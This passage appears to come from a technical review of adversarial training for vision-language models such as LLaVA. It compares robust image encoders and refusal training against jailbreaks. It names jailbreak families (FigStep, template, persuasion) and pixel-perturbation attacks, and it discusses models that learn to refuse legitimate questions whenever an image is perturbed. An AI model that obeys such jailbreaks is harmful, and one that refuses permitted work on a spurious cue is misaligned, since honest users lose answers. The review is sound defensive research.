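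Malik's team also tested Align+AT against C&W, a family of attacks named after Nicholas Carlini and David Wagner, and found that it performed about as well as under APGD. This makes it less likely that the model had merely adapted to one attack algorithm, but it doesn't rule out gradient masking, because C&W also relies on gradients.

### The larger gains came earlier

Both papers open with much larger numbers. Malik and colleagues claim average gains of 28 CIDEr points and 11.7 percentage points in question answering from "end-to-end multimodal training". These figures compare FARE with Align, whose projector and language model were trained only on clean images, so they don't measure the effect of end-to-end adversarial training. Wang and colleagues claim that Δ²LLaVA improves on earlier methods by about 30% in captioning and 20% in question answering, but these figures combine the effects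 of a new encoder and adversarial instruction tuning.

The earlier calculation showed that most of the improvement in Malik's study came before adversarial instruction tuning. The table below gives the same calculation for Wang's study. Each score is an average over the study's captioning or question-answering datasets, and the last column is the share of the total improvement over FARE that came before adversarial instruction tuning.

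| Study, task and attack budget | FARE | Robust encoder, clean tuning | Robust encoder, adversarial tuning | Share before adversarial tuning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wang, captions, 4/255 | 41.4 | 81.2 | 83.9 | 94% |
| Wang, captions, 8/255 | 23.4 | 60.5 | 63.2 | 93% |
| Malik, captions, 8/255 | 13.0 | 41.6 | 43.5 | 94% |
| Wang, questions, 4/255 | 20.4 | 44.7 | 48.0 | 88% |
| Wang, questions, 8/255 | 12.5 | 29.4 | 37.5 | 68% |
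| Malik, questions, 8/255 | 14.2 | 25.9 | 30.2 | 73% |

The studies agree strikingly well, but they aren't fully independent. Malik's team took their encoder from earlier work by Zeyu Wang, Cihang Xie and colleagues, and Wang and Xie also wrote *Double Visual Defense*.

The comparison with FARE is also less fair in Wang's study than in Malik's. ΔCLIP is a ViT-H, which has about twice as many parameters as FARE's ViT-L. It takes images at 336 by 336 pixels, while the FARE model in Wang's study takes them at 224 by 224, so it divides each image into 576 patches instead of 256. It was also trained on a web-scale collection of captioned images. Any of these differences could have helped ΔCLIP, and Wang's team didn't test them separately.

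Malik's team removed two of the differences, size and resolution. Their main encoder, AdvXLCLIP-L, is a ViT-L like FARE's, and they retrained FARE at 336 by 336 pixels. The 28-point gap remained, so neither can explain it. The encoder's training data seems to matter far more. AdvXL-G is a much larger encoder that had further adversarial training on ImageNet after its web-scale training. With it, LLaVA's average caption score under APGD-Ensemble was only 34.4, compared with 41.6 with the smaller encoder, which did not have that last stage.

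Malik's results also include a comparison that complicates the case for end-to-end training. The team put AdvXLCLIP-H, a larger version of Align's encoder, into LLaVA and tuned the model on clean images only. Under APGD-Ensemble at 8/255, it scored 57.2 on COCO and 31.3 on Flickr30k, while Align+AT, with the smaller encoder, scored 56.2 and 30.8. The larger encoder thus helped captioning slightly more than adversarial instruction tuning did, without lowering clean caption scores. Align+AT did better on question answering, with 31.4% against 26.9% on OKVQA and 18.4% against 17.8% on TextVQA.

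### Are gains this small real?

Neither team reports error bars or repeated training runs for these comparisons, but the accuracy figures allow a rough check. If each answer earns between 0 and 1 point and the average is p, the variance per question is at most p(1 − p). For two models tested on n questions each, the standard error of the difference is then at most

$$\sqrt{\frac{p_1(1-p_1) + p_2(1-p_2)}{n}}$$

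Malik's four datasets together contain 2,000 questions, and the average scores are 0.259 and 0.302, so the standard error of the gain is 1.4 percentage points. The measured gain of 4.3 points is three times as large, so the choice of test questions is unlikely to explain it. For a single dataset of 500 questions, the standard error is two to three points. The gain of 1.9 points on TextVQA is smaller than that, and the gains of about five points on the other three datasets are less than twice as large. In Wang's study, the gain of 11.3 points on VQAv2 at 8/255 is more than three and a half standard errors, while the gain of 1.3 points on TextVQA at 4/255 is less than half a standard error.

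This calculation is conservative because it treats the two models' results as independent. If both models answered the same questions, hard questions would have lowered both scores, and the difference between the scores would vary less than the formula implies.

CIDEr scores have no such simple bound, because the score for a single image can range from zero to well over 100. If scores varied across images with a standard deviation of 50 points, the standard error for a difference over two datasets of 500 images each would be about 2.2 points, more than the 1.9 points that Align+AT gained. Caption scores improved in all six comparisons, so some real effect seems likely. But the six comparisons involve only three adversarially tuned models, so they are weaker evidence than six independent comparisons would be.

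Publishing each image's score for both models would allow a much more sensitive test without extra computation. Readers still couldn't tell how much the result depends on the training run, because two runs of the same recipe start from different random values and use the examples in a different order, which produces slightly different models.

The variants that Malik's team trained while choosing their settings are a partial substitute. Each used the same robust encoder, frozen during instruction tuning, and was tested against APGD-Ensemble at 8/255.

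| Variant | Average caption score | Average accuracy on questions |
|---|---|---|
| Align (no adversarial tuning) | 41.6 | 25.9% |
| One PGD step | 42.1 | 27.3% |
| Three PGD steps (Align+AT) | 43.5 | 30.2% |
| Five PGD steps | 42.7 | 29.8% |
| Three steps, with the projector's first training stage also adversarial | 42.0 | 30.7% |

(The paper labels the scores for different numbers of steps as COCO and VQAv2, but the figures for three steps match its averages over all the datasets.)

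Every adversarially tuned variant beat Align on both tasks, which is stronger evidence than a comparison of just two models. But Align+AT is the best of the four on captions, and the team seem to have chosen it using the same images on which they reported its score, which tends to favour a variant that did well on those images by chance. Averaged over the four variants, the gain is 1.0 CIDEr points on captions and 3.6 percentage points on question answering. The drop from three steps to five is probably also noise, since a stronger training attack should not produce a weaker model. The gain in question answering therefore looks real, at perhaps three to five points, while the caption gain could be as low as one point.

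### Why questions improve more than captions

CIDEr points and percentage points measure different things, but the relative gains are also larger for question answering than for captioning. Align+AT's caption score is about 5% higher than Align's, and its question-answering accuracy is about 16% higher. At 8/255, Δ²LLaVA⁸ improved on ΔLLaVA by 6% on COCO and 27% on VQAv2.

The form of the answers may be one reason. Almost every word in an answer such as "Ferris wheel" depends on the image, and the model needs only those few words to be marked correct. A caption has to name several things correctly to match the captions people wrote.

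Adversarial training may also have raised robust accuracy on visual questions by teaching the language model to rely more on the question and less on an image that is often misleading. Many questions are partly answerable without the picture. For example, "yellow" is usually the right answer to "What colour is the banana?" An attack on the pixels has little effect on an answer that barely depends on them, so robust accuracy could rise without the model becoming any better at interpreting attacked images. Captions offer far less scope for such guessing, and they improved much less. VQAv2 pairs each question with similar images that have different answers, which was meant to weaken this shortcut but did not remove it.

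One result suggests that the shortcut is not the whole explanation. Align+AT did slightly better than Align on POPE, a test of whether a model can tell if a particular object is present in an unaltered image, so it still uses the image. A direct check would be to ask both models the questions with a blank image. If Align+AT beat Align by as much there as it did under attack, guessing would explain most of the improvement.

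The choice of dataset may also affect the results. LLaVA-1.5's instruction data draws heavily on COCO photographs and includes training questions from VQAv2, but contains nothing from Flickr30k. In both studies COCO captions improved by three to five points and Flickr30k captions by about one point or less. This would fit a defence that works best on familiar kinds of images, but VizWiz is also absent from the instruction data and still gained 5.1 points.

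### Should the encoder keep learning?

The two teams made opposite choices about whether to train the encoder, and their evidence conflicts. Malik's team froze it in Align+AT. When they trained it along with the projector and language model, the average caption score under APGD-Ensemble fell from 43.5 to 35.1. Align alone scored 41.6, so adversarial instruction tuning did harm in this form. They conclude that the training should preserve what a robust encoder has already learned.

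Wang's team trained the encoder and still saw gains. Their reduced learning rate for the encoder may have kept it from changing much. They don't report a version with a frozen encoder, so Δ²LLaVA might have done even better with one.

They mention LoRA only for Δ²LLaVA, which suggests that they trained all the weights of the language model in their control, ΔLLaVA. If so, the two models differ in their images, how the encoder was treated and how the language model was trained. A cleaner control would follow Δ²LLaVA's recipe exactly but use unaltered images. Malik's comparison avoids this problem because the team tuned Align and Align+AT in the same way apart from the images.

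### Which models researchers have tried

Both direct studies use LLaVA-1.5. Malik's team also tested a robust encoder in OpenFlamingo-7B, which feeds image features into its language model through additional attention layers. The robust encoder beat both CLIP and FARE, but this OpenFlamingo model, like Align, had no adversarial instruction tuning. The result therefore supports the choice of encoder but does not test this section's method.

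LLaVA-1.5 dates from 2023, and no published study appears to apply the method to newer families such as Qwen-VL or InternVL. The closest work on a newer model is *Improving Generalization Robustness of Multimodal RLVR* (2026), which adds adversarial perturbations to reinforcement learning on Qwen2.5-VL-7B, where the model earns a reward when a program can verify its answer. The main method perturbs the vectors that represent the user's instruction, to make the model robust to rewording. A side experiment compared perturbing the image, the text or both during training. Only training that included image-side perturbations made the model robust to them, while training on text perturbations provided most of the robustness to rewording. This supports the idea that a model must be trained on a given kind of attack to resist it, but it doesn't show how well correct-answer training against pixel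 attacks would work on Qwen.

Researchers have tested other defences on newer models. *Diagnosing and Repairing Unsafe Channels in Vision-Language Models* (2026) reports that projecting internal features onto a "safety subspace" kept Qwen2.5-VL and LLaVA-OneVision largely safe under APGD. This defence targets harmful replies and does not involve training on perturbed images with correct answers.

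Others still prefer to train only the encoder. Wang and colleagues, the DAFT group (not the ΔLLaVA team), argue that adversarially tuning a model for each task takes a lot of resources and doesn't scale. This objection applies less to instruction tuning, which covers many tasks in a single run.

Commercial developers may use the method without publishing it, so academic papers can't show whether they do. Results on LLaVA-1.5 also don't automatically carry over to newer models. Qwen2.5-VL has an image encoder that its developers trained themselves, so the robust versions of CLIP don't fit it without further training. Anyone repeating the experiment on Qwen2.5-VL would first have to make its encoder robust, because Wang's and Malik's teams both found that the method fails on an ordinary encoder.

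## Why training fails on a fragile image encoder

Adversarial instruction tuning improved models with robust encoders but ruined LLaVA models with ordinary ones. Wang and colleagues tried it on a LLaVA with the original CLIP encoder and reported only a "completely crashed model". Malik and colleagues ran the same kind of experiment, using the Align+AT settings with CLIP in place of the robust encoder, and published the scores.

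| Test | Average caption score, ordinary → adversarial tuning | Average accuracy on questions, ordinary → adversarial tuning |
|---|---|---|
| Unaltered images | 100.3 → 54.8 | 54.5% → 36.5% |
| APGD, 4/255 | 9.6 → 3.3 | 14.0% → 8.4% |
| APGD, 8/255 | 5.1 → 1.8 | 12.5% → 5.9% |
| APGD-Ensemble, 8/255 | 1.1 → below 1 | 0% → below 1% |

Adversarial training usually makes a model more robust but reduces its clean performance somewhat. This model lost nearly half its clean caption score without becoming more robust. Even at 4/255, the attack budget used in its training, it did worse than the undefended model. Its clean caption score fell more on unfamiliar photographs, by 59% on Flickr30k compared with 36% on COCO.

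The two teams may have seen different failures. Malik's team kept the encoder frozen. If Wang's team followed their usual recipe, they let the encoder adapt and training still failed. But they don't describe the settings of the failed run, and it could also have crashed for a more mundane reason, such as too high a learning rate.

### What a language model can learn from corrupted features

The most likely explanation is that an attack can move CLIP's features a long way. The cosine similarity between the projected features of attacked and clean images was only 0.53 in the undefended LLaVA, whereas Malik and colleagues measured about 0.95 in Align+AT. Align+AT's language model therefore receives nearly the same vectors whether or not the image has been attacked. With CLIP, an attack changes the vectors substantially, and the attacker has a lot of control over what they become.

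Suppose the attacker could choose those vectors freely. They would then carry no information about the photograph, and the model could do no better than answer from the prompt alone. Let L_blind be the lowest average loss that such a blind model can reach. Changing the pixels has no effect on a model that ignores them, so its loss is the same under every attack. Perfectly optimised adversarial training could therefore never end with a higher loss than this:

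$$\min_{\theta}\; \mathbb{E}\left[\max_{\|\delta\|_\infty \le \varepsilon} \mathcal{L}(\theta; x+\delta, p, y)\right] \le \mathcal{L}_{\text{blind}}$$

Using the image lowers the training loss only if enough of its information survives the attack. For example, on a yes-or-no question whose two answers are equally common, a model that ignores the image gives each answer a probability of 0.5, for a loss of 0.69. A model that gives a probability of 0.9 to whichever answer the image features indicate has a loss of 0.11 when the features are right and 2.30 when an attack has reversed them. Its average loss is 0.33 if the attack succeeds on 10% of images, but rises above 0.69 if the attack succeeds on more than about 27%, at which point ignoring the image gives a lower loss.

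With CLIP, the attack succeeds on nearly every image. Training may then lower the loss by making the language model depend less on the image. The model would also make less use of clean images, which would explain why clean performance falls. Both the shift in the features and the fall in the scores have been measured, but the link between them is conjecture. Malik's team say only that adversarial training on fragile features can destabilise the alignment between image and text.

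The damaged model's scores rule out the simplest version of this account, in which the model ignores the image completely. Such a model would give the same reply to a clean photograph and an attacked version of it. The damaged model scored 77.4 on clean COCO images and 4.1 under APGD at 4/255, so its captions still depended heavily on the image. On VQAv2, its accuracy fell from 49.0% to 14.7% under the same attack. Answering "yes" to every question would have scored higher, so the training evidently failed to find even a solution that ignores the image.

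Part of the problem may be that adversarial training uses no clean images. A robust encoder produces almost the same vectors for perturbed images as for clean ones, so training on perturbed images also prepares the model for clean ones. CLIP produces different vectors for the two, so the model may gradually lose the ability to interpret clean images. One result is slight evidence against this explanation. When Malik's team also used perturbed images in LLaVA's first training stage, so that the model saw no clean images at all, its clean caption score rose from 54.8 to 60.8.

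The training attack may also have been too weak. Three PGD steps could leave a recognisable pattern in the features, and the language model could learn to correct for that pattern without becoming more resistant to the 100-step attack used in testing. Image classifiers trained on one-step attacks can have a similar problem, called catastrophic overfitting.

Repeating the CLIP run with more measurements would help distinguish these explanations. Researchers would record the loss on clean images, on clean images swapped between examples, and on images attacked with 3 steps and with 100. They would also train one model on the prompts alone and another on batches that are half clean and half perturbed.

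- If the model learns to ignore the image, swapping images should hardly change the loss, and the clean loss should approach that of the prompt-only model.
- If it lacks practice on clean images, the half-clean batches should restore the clean caption score to around 100 while leaving the robust score near zero.
- If the training attack is too weak, the loss should be low under three steps and high under 100.

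Another test would be to apply adversarial instruction tuning to a model that has both a fragile and a robust encoder. Malik, Shamshad and colleagues (2025), in *Robust-LLaVA*, built such a model from CLIP and the robust AdvXL-G, each with its own projector, and trained it on clean images. Under APGD at 4/255 it scored 18.1 on COCO, compared with 93.2 for AdvXL-G alone. The language model had learned to rely on both encoders, so an attacker needed to corrupt only CLIP's features. If adversarial instruction tuning teaches a model to disregard features that an attack can corrupt, this model should learn to disregard CLIP, and its score should rise towards 93.

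### Making the encoder robust first

Adversarial training doesn't always need a robust starting point. FARE starts from the same fragile CLIP, and Wang and colleagues trained ΔCLIP from scratch. Both methods train the encoder itself and compute the loss directly from its features. Instruction tuning helps a fragile encoder much less, because its only target is the answer text at the language model's output.

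ΔCLIP's training is an adversarial version of the contrastive method that produced CLIP. The program takes a batch of N images and their captions, and trains the encoder to match each image to its own caption. For image i, one half of the loss is

$$\ell_i = -\log \frac{\exp\!\big(\cos(f(x_i+\delta_i),\, g(y_i))/\tau\big)}{\sum_{k=1}^{N} \exp\!\big(\cos(f(x_i+\delta_i),\, g(y_k))/\tau\big)}$$

where f is the image encoder, g the text encoder, y_i the image's caption and τ a learned constant that controls how sharply the loss separates good matches from bad ones. The other half compares each caption with all the images. PGD changes the pixels to raise the loss, which pulls the image's features towards the wrong captions, and the update then trains f to restore the correct match.

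Suppose a batch has two captions, and a photograph's features have a cosine similarity of 0.30 with "a dog on a beach" and 0.20 with "a man on a skateboard". With τ = 0.05, the correct caption gets a probability of 88%. If an attack changes the similarities to 0.22 and 0.28, that probability falls to 23% and the loss rises from 0.13 to 1.46. (These numbers are invented.)

Wang's team first trained the text encoder on clean data and then froze it, so the captions gave the image encoder fixed targets. ΔCLIP's features don't have to stay close to those of the original CLIP, as FARE's do.

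The images came from DataComp-1B, a web collection of over a billion captioned images. The team mixed the original captions with synthetic ones in equal parts. They also added a captioning loss, which had improved clean and robust performance in early experiments. Training ran in three stages.

| Image size | Patches per image | PGD steps | Budget | Training samples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 112 × 112 | 64 | 2 | 4/255 | 5.12 billion |
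| 224 × 224 | 256 | 3 | 4/255 | 512 million |
| 336 × 336 | 576 | 4 | 8/255 | 128 million |

Nearly 90% of the samples were small images with a two-step attack, which keeps the cost of training at this scale down.

The team then tested the encoders by having them choose the class name that best matched each image. Under attack at 4/255, ΔCLIP was right on 60.0% of ImageNet photographs, compared with 35.4% for FARE and 0% for the original CLIP. The gap was far larger on Stanford Cars, a dataset of car models, at 88.0% against 12.7%. Wang's team suspect that FARE's short training on ImageNet makes it overfit to that kind of image. ΔCLIP's larger size may also contribute. On EuroSAT, a set of satellite images, ΔCLIP did worse than FARE, scoring 5.0% against 11.1%.

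The encoders in Malik's study came from a similar project, AdvXL. Wang, Li and colleagues (*Revisiting Adversarial Training at Scale*, 2024) trained large image encoders adversarially, first on web data, using targets from CLIP's frozen text encoder, and then on ImageNet. According to the project's code release, they trained one of these models on billions of images at 84 by 84 pixels, then on 38.4 million at 224 and only 6.4 million at 336.

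Malik and colleagues tested the same size of network with the ImageNet stage (AdvXL-H) and without it (AdvXLCLIP-H). Under APGD-Ensemble at 8/255, leaving the stage out raised the COCO caption score from 43.9 to 57.2. On clean images, it raised accuracy on TextVQA, which asks about writing in photographs, from 21.0% to 42.3%. Training on ImageNet's class labels does little to make an encoder preserve the text in an image, whereas web captions often repeat that text.

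### Can a quick test identify a suitable encoder?

Training a whole LLaVA is an expensive way to find out whether an encoder suits it. In their 2025 paper, Malik and colleagues introduced a cheaper test, which checks whether a robust encoder's features can be translated into CLIP's. With both encoders frozen, the program learns a matrix W from ImageNet images x₁ to x_B by minimising

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{align}}(W) = \frac{1}{B}\sum_{i=1}^{B} \left\| \phi_c(x_i) - W\phi_r(x_i) \right\|_2^2$$

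where φ_c is CLIP's image encoder and φ_r the robust one. The program then classifies images from several datasets by comparing Wφ_r(x) with CLIP's embeddings of the class names, while ten steps of PGD try to cause errors within a budget of 1/255. To do well, an encoder needs features that are stable under attack and contain much of what CLIP's features contain. The test involves no language model, and W takes only six passes over the data to train.

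AdvXL-H and AdvXL-G, which were trained on web images and text, classified between 40% and 85% of attacked images correctly, depending on the dataset. Smaller encoders adversarially trained on ImageNet alone stayed below 60% on every dataset. Because these ranges overlap, the test can be used to rank encoders but not to set a passing score.

One of the weaker encoders, ViT-B/16, also did badly in LLaVA, as the test had predicted. Its clean scores, 54.3 for captions and 36.6% for questions, are almost identical to those of the CLIP model that adversarial tuning had damaged. Under APGD at 4/255, however, the ViT-B/16 model still scored 36.6 on captions, while the damaged CLIP model scored 3.3. ViT-B/16's features are fairly stable but contain too little information, while CLIP's are rich but easy to corrupt. Adversarial instruction tuning needs an encoder that is both stable and informative.

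Malik's team conclude that adversarial training on images with text is what makes an encoder suitable. ViT-B/16 is weak evidence for this, since it also differs in size and amount of training data. *Finetune Like You Pretrain* (2026) offers a closer comparison, though for classification rather than captioning. When it fine-tuned CLIP's encoder with an adversarial contrastive loss, ImageNet images with their class names brought no improvement over earlier methods, but web images with their captions made the encoder considerably more robust. So the contrastive loss alone was not enough, and the variety of the images and captions seems to matter.

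The alignment test has had little validation. Of the robust encoders in the published comparison, only AdvXL-H, AdvXL-G and ViT-B/16 also have results in LLaVA, and the comparison omits the two AdvXLCLIP encoders, which did best in LLaVA. AdvXL was also trained with CLIP's text encoder, so its features should be easy to translate into CLIP's. An equally good encoder trained with a different text encoder might do worse on the test but still work well in LLaVA with a projector trained for it.

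It is also unclear how robust an encoder has to be for adversarial instruction tuning to help. Malik's team call robust features a strict prerequisite, but they tested the method on only two encoders, the completely fragile CLIP and the very robust AdvXLCLIP-L. FARE's robustness lies between the two. Testing versions of FARE trained with different budgets would show whether the method starts to help at some threshold or helps gradually more as the encoder becomes more robust.

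### Freezing or updating a robust encoder

Developers who start with a robust encoder still have to decide whether to keep training it. The two teams' results conflict, but they are easier to compare side by side because Wang's team also tested Δ²LLaVA⁴ at 8/255, twice its training budget. The scores are captioning averages under each team's strongest attack at that budget.

| | AdvXLCLIP-L (Malik) | ΔCLIP (Wang) |
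|---|---|---|
| Network size | ViT-L | ViT-H |
| Attack during instruction tuning | 3 steps, 4/255 | 3 steps, 4/255 |
| Encoder's learning rate when updated | Not specified | 1/20 of the base rate |
| Ordinary instruction tuning | 41.6 | 60.5 |
| Adversarial tuning, encoder frozen | 43.5 | No result |
| Adversarial tuning, encoder updated | 35.1 | 63.5 |

The training attack and test budget were the same in both studies, so neither explains why updating the encoder coincided with a loss of 6.5 points in one and a gain of 3.0 in the other. The most obvious possible explanation is the learning rate. Malik and colleagues used LLaVA's default settings, but the usual recipe freezes the encoder, so the defaults don't specify a learning rate for it. If they trained it at the base rate, its weights could have changed much more than those of Wang's encoder, ΔCLIP. ΔCLIP is also larger, and its last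 stage of pretraining used four attack steps and a budget of 8/255, so it may have started out robust enough to tolerate some loss.

In Malik's study, updating the encoder did more damage under stronger attacks. Under plain APGD at 4/255, the model with the updated encoder scored 79.4 on captions, close to the frozen-encoder model's 81.2. At 8/255 the scores were 59.3 and 65.3, and under APGD-Ensemble the gap widened to 8.4 points. The updated encoder still resisted attacks like those in its recent training but had lost robustness to stronger ones. This may be because features learned from billions of perturbed images drifted towards ones that only had to withstand three attack steps. A lower learning rate would slow that drift.

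Researchers could settle the matter by training LLaVA with each encoder at encoder learning rates of zero, one twentieth of the base rate and the full base rate, keeping all other settings the same and repeating each run several times. If the learning rate explains the conflict, both encoders should do well at one twentieth and badly at the full rate. If AdvXLCLIP-L loses robustness even at one twentieth, the encoders themselves explain the conflict. A frozen ΔCLIP would be the most useful single addition because it would show whether updating the encoder contributed to Wang's gains. Until someone runs these tests, freezing the encoder is the safer choice because it preserves whatever robustness the encoder had.

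There is less reason to start adversarial training earlier, in the stage where only the projector learns. Malik's team tried this with the robust encoder frozen, using perturbed images in both stages. Under APGD-Ensemble, the scores differed too little from Align+AT's to interpret from single runs. The clean caption score fell from 92.1 to 89.3, and the score under plain APGD at 4/255 fell from 81.2 to 77.9. The projector probably gains little from the extra training because a robust encoder already removes most of the perturbation's effect, and the projector also trains on perturbed images in the second stage.

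## Training on perturbed images with refusals

Training with correct answers protects people who ask an honest question about a picture that somebody else has altered. In a jailbreak, the attacker wants a helpful answer, so developers train the model on a refusal instead.

The training attack changes as well. For an ordinary question, PGD makes the correct answer improbable. For a harmful request, developers usually make a harmful reply, y_harm, more probable and then train the model to give the refusal, y_ref, to the resulting image:

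$$\delta^* = \arg\min_{\|\delta\|_\infty \le \varepsilon} \mathcal{L}(\theta; x+\delta, p, y_{\text{harm}}), \qquad \min_{\theta}\; \mathcal{L}(\theta; x+\delta^*, p, y_{\text{ref}})$$

An attack that only lowered the probability of the refusal would be closer to the original min-max formula, but it could succeed by making the model write harmless nonsense. Targeting a harmful reply avoids this, but the attack and the training then optimize different quantities, so Danskin's theorem doesn't apply. The two quantities are still linked, because the probabilities of all possible replies add up to one. If a model gives a fixed refusal a probability of 0.99 on some perturbed image, all the harmful replies together have a probability of at most 0.01.

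### When noise becomes a signal to refuse

Whether a model should answer or refuse depends on the request alone. A perturbation should make no difference.

| | Benign request | Harmful request |
|---|---|---|
| Unaltered image | Correct answer | Refusal |
| Perturbed image | Correct answer | Refusal |

A harmful request can be in the image as well as in the prompt. The FigStep attack, for example, puts a harmful instruction in the image as ordinary text.

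A developer might include only two of these combinations: ordinary questions about unaltered images and harmful requests with perturbed ones. At least four rules for when to refuse would fit that training set equally well.

| Rule the model might learn | Unaltered, benign | Unaltered, harmful | Perturbed, benign | Perturbed, harmful |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Refuse harmful requests | Answer | Refuse | Answer | Refuse |
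| Refuse perturbed images | Answer | Answer | Refuse | Refuse |
| Refuse if either is present | Answer | Refuse | Refuse | Refuse |
| Refuse only if both are present | Answer | Answer | Answer | Refuse |

Only the rule "refuse harmful requests" is right, but all four rules give the correct reply in the two combinations in the training set, so the loss doesn't distinguish between them. Adding benign questions about perturbed images would penalise the two rules that refuse whenever the image is perturbed. Adding harmful requests with unaltered images would penalise the two rules that answer those requests. Leaving out these harmful requests is less serious if the model has already had ordinary safety training.

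If a model refuses whenever it detects noise, anyone could perturb a public photograph to stop the model from discussing it with honest users. Such a model might still look very safe in a jailbreak test.

How easily a model learns the shortcut should depend on its encoder. An attack moves the original CLIP's features a long way, which gives the language model a clear sign that the image has been altered. Align+AT's features hardly move, so the signal is much weaker. Studies of refusal training have mostly used models with ordinary encoders, where the shortcut is easiest to learn.

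It would not be enough to add benign questions with just any noise. A perturbation that makes a harmful reply probable may shift the features differently from one that makes "a dog on a beach" improbable, and the model could learn to refuse only the first kind. One way to cover all four combinations is to add the two kinds of adversarial training together and include unaltered images in both:

$$\min_{\theta}\;\; \mathbb{E}_{\text{benign}}\big[\mathcal{L}(\theta; x+\delta_b, p, y_{\text{answer}})\big] + \lambda\, \mathbb{E}_{\text{harmful}}\big[\mathcal{L}(\theta; x+\delta_h, p, y_{\text{ref}})\big]$$

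λ sets the balance between the two tasks. For benign questions, δ_b would sometimes be zero, sometimes the perturbation that most damages the correct answer, and sometimes one computed to elicit a harmful reply to a different request. For harmful requests, δ_h would sometimes be zero and otherwise come from the jailbreak attack. None of the published refusal methods described here does all of this.

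### ProEAT's two stages

ProEAT, the method of Lu and colleagues, first trains the projector alone. If F_p(x) is the projector's output for an image x, the loss is

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{proj}} = \left\| F_p(x+\delta) - F_p(x) \right\|_2^2$$

PGD changes the pixels to increase this distance, and the update changes the projector to reduce it. The formula resembles FARE's but has no frozen copy to provide a fixed target. Both terms depend on the projector being trained, so a projector that gave every image the same output would have zero loss while discarding all information about the image. Halving every output would also cut the loss to a quarter without making an attacked image any harder to distinguish from the original.

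The projector evidently didn't collapse, because the model could still answer ordinary questions. It started from working weights, and limited training may not have changed them much. Using the original projector's output for the unaltered image as the target would remove the risk of collapse with almost no extra computation.

The projector stage could make the noise shortcut less likely. If the projector gives nearly the same vectors for an image with and without the perturbation, the language model can't use the perturbation as a cue. But the next stage keeps training the projector without the loss that encourages this similarity, so the similarity may not last.

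In that joint stage, the projector and language model learn from two losses:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{adv}} = -\log P_\theta(y_{\text{ref}} \mid x_{\text{adv}}, p_{\text{adv}}), \qquad \mathcal{L}_{\text{clean}} = -\log P_\theta(y \mid x, p)$$

The refusal loss uses 520 harmful questions from AdvBench, a public collection. Lu's team paired them with ImageNet photographs, which they perturbed with a budget of 8/255, apparently in ten steps. An automated search also adds a string of tokens to each question to make a harmful reply more likely, so the refusal training covers altered text as well as altered images. The clean loss uses ordinary questions and answers from the models' original training data.

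These are the two combinations that leave the rule undetermined. The pairing also introduces another possible cue, because an ImageNet photograph is unrelated to the harmful question paired with it, whereas ordinary training questions are about their pictures. A model could reduce the loss by refusing whenever the question and the image don't match.

### How ProEAT balances refusals and answers

Too much weight on refusals makes a model useless, and too little leaves it unsafe. Lu's team adjust the balance automatically. At each step t, the program updates a moving average of each loss:

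$$M_t = \beta M_{t-1} + (1-\beta)\mathcal{L}_t, \qquad W_{\text{adv}} = \frac{M_{\text{adv}}}{M_{\text{adv}} + M_{\text{clean}}}, \qquad W_{\text{clean}} = \frac{M_{\text{clean}}}{M_{\text{adv}} + M_{\text{clean}}}$$

The constant β controls how slowly the average changes. The program also keeps both weights within fixed limits. If the average refusal loss is 3.0 and the average clean loss is 1.0, the weights are 0.75 and 0.25, so the update depends mostly on refusals. If the average refusal loss later falls to 0.2 while the average clean loss stays at 1.0, the weights become 0.17 and 0.83.

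The scheme thus gives more weight to whichever loss is larger, though a larger loss doesn't always mean the model is doing worse. A photograph can be described well in many ways, so even an excellent model gives any particular description a fairly low probability, while a refusal with fixed wording can reach a loss near zero. Late in training, most of the weight should therefore go to ordinary answers. This helps limit needless refusals, but it results as much from how the texts are worded as from what the model still has to learn.

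On Bunny-1.0-4B, a smaller VLM, the average attack success rate was 6% without the automatic weights and 7% in the configuration Lu's team preferred. The weights made no clear difference to safety, but accuracy on ordinary questions was slightly lower without them.

ProEAT also adds a term that compares both losses with those of a reference model, which Lu's team describe as guidance. Written out, it is

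$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{ref}} = \alpha\Big( W_{\text{clean}}\big(\mathcal{L}_{\text{clean}} - \mathcal{L}^{\text{ref}}_{\text{clean}}\big) + W_{\text{adv}}\big(\mathcal{L}_{\text{adv}} - \mathcal{L}^{\text{ref}}_{\text{adv}}\big) \Big)$$

If the reference model is fixed, its losses are constants with no gradient. If the weights W are also held constant during an update, the gradient of this term is α times the gradient of the loss the model was already minimising. As written, the term therefore rescales the update by a factor of 1 + α and can't steer the model towards the reference model's behaviour.

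The wording of the refusals mattered more. Lu's team tried one fixed reply, beginning "I'm sorry, but I can't", and varied replies written by GPT-4. The model learned the fixed reply more easily but also used it on legitimate questions. Its accuracy was 50.5% with the fixed reply and 57.7% with the varied ones. Every harmful example with the fixed reply raised the probability of the same few opening words, which probably made them more likely after ordinary questions too.

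### Do ProEAT's results show resistance to pixel attacks?

Lu and colleagues' main result is a drop in LLaVA's "weighted" attack success rate from 0.452 to 0.054. Despite its name, this rate is the plain average over five attack types from JailBreakV-28K, a collection of ready-made jailbreaks. Three types reword a harmful request or place it in a misleading prompt. FigStep uses pictures of text, and the "query-relevant" attack uses generated pictures related to the request. The comparison includes LLaVA with a robust encoder trained by FARE's method and LLaVA with VLGuard, which fine-tunes the model on curated safe and unsafe examples without adversarial training.

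| Attack | No defence | Robust encoder | VLGuard | ProEAT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logic (text) | 64% | 68% | 5% | 0% |
| Persuade (text) | 25% | 28% | 1% | 1% |
| Template (text) | 69% | 64% | 50% | 8% |
| FigStep (image) | 36% | 34% | 0% | 18% |
| Query-relevant (image) | 32% | 25% | 0% | 0% |
| Average | 45.2% | 43.8% | 11.2% | 5.4% |

These attacks all use images containing lettering or generated scenes that people can recognise, rather than computed pixel perturbations, and the attacker needs no access to the model's gradients. The results therefore can't show whether training on perturbed images made LLaVA resistant to them.

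VLGuard also matches or beats ProEAT on both image attacks. ProEAT has a lower average only because of the template attack, which is a text attack. Without it, VLGuard would average 1.5% and ProEAT 4.8%. On MM-SafetyBench, a test with 13 categories of unsafe request and pictures that contain the harmful keywords, the rate fell from 29% to 1% with ProEAT and to zero with VLGuard. Learning to refuse harmful requests seems to be enough to stop these image attacks, whether or not the training images contain noise.

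Yin and colleagues warn that ordinary safety training is less effective against sophisticated perturbations computed with full access to the model, so VLGuard's good results do not mean that such training would stop a pixel attack.

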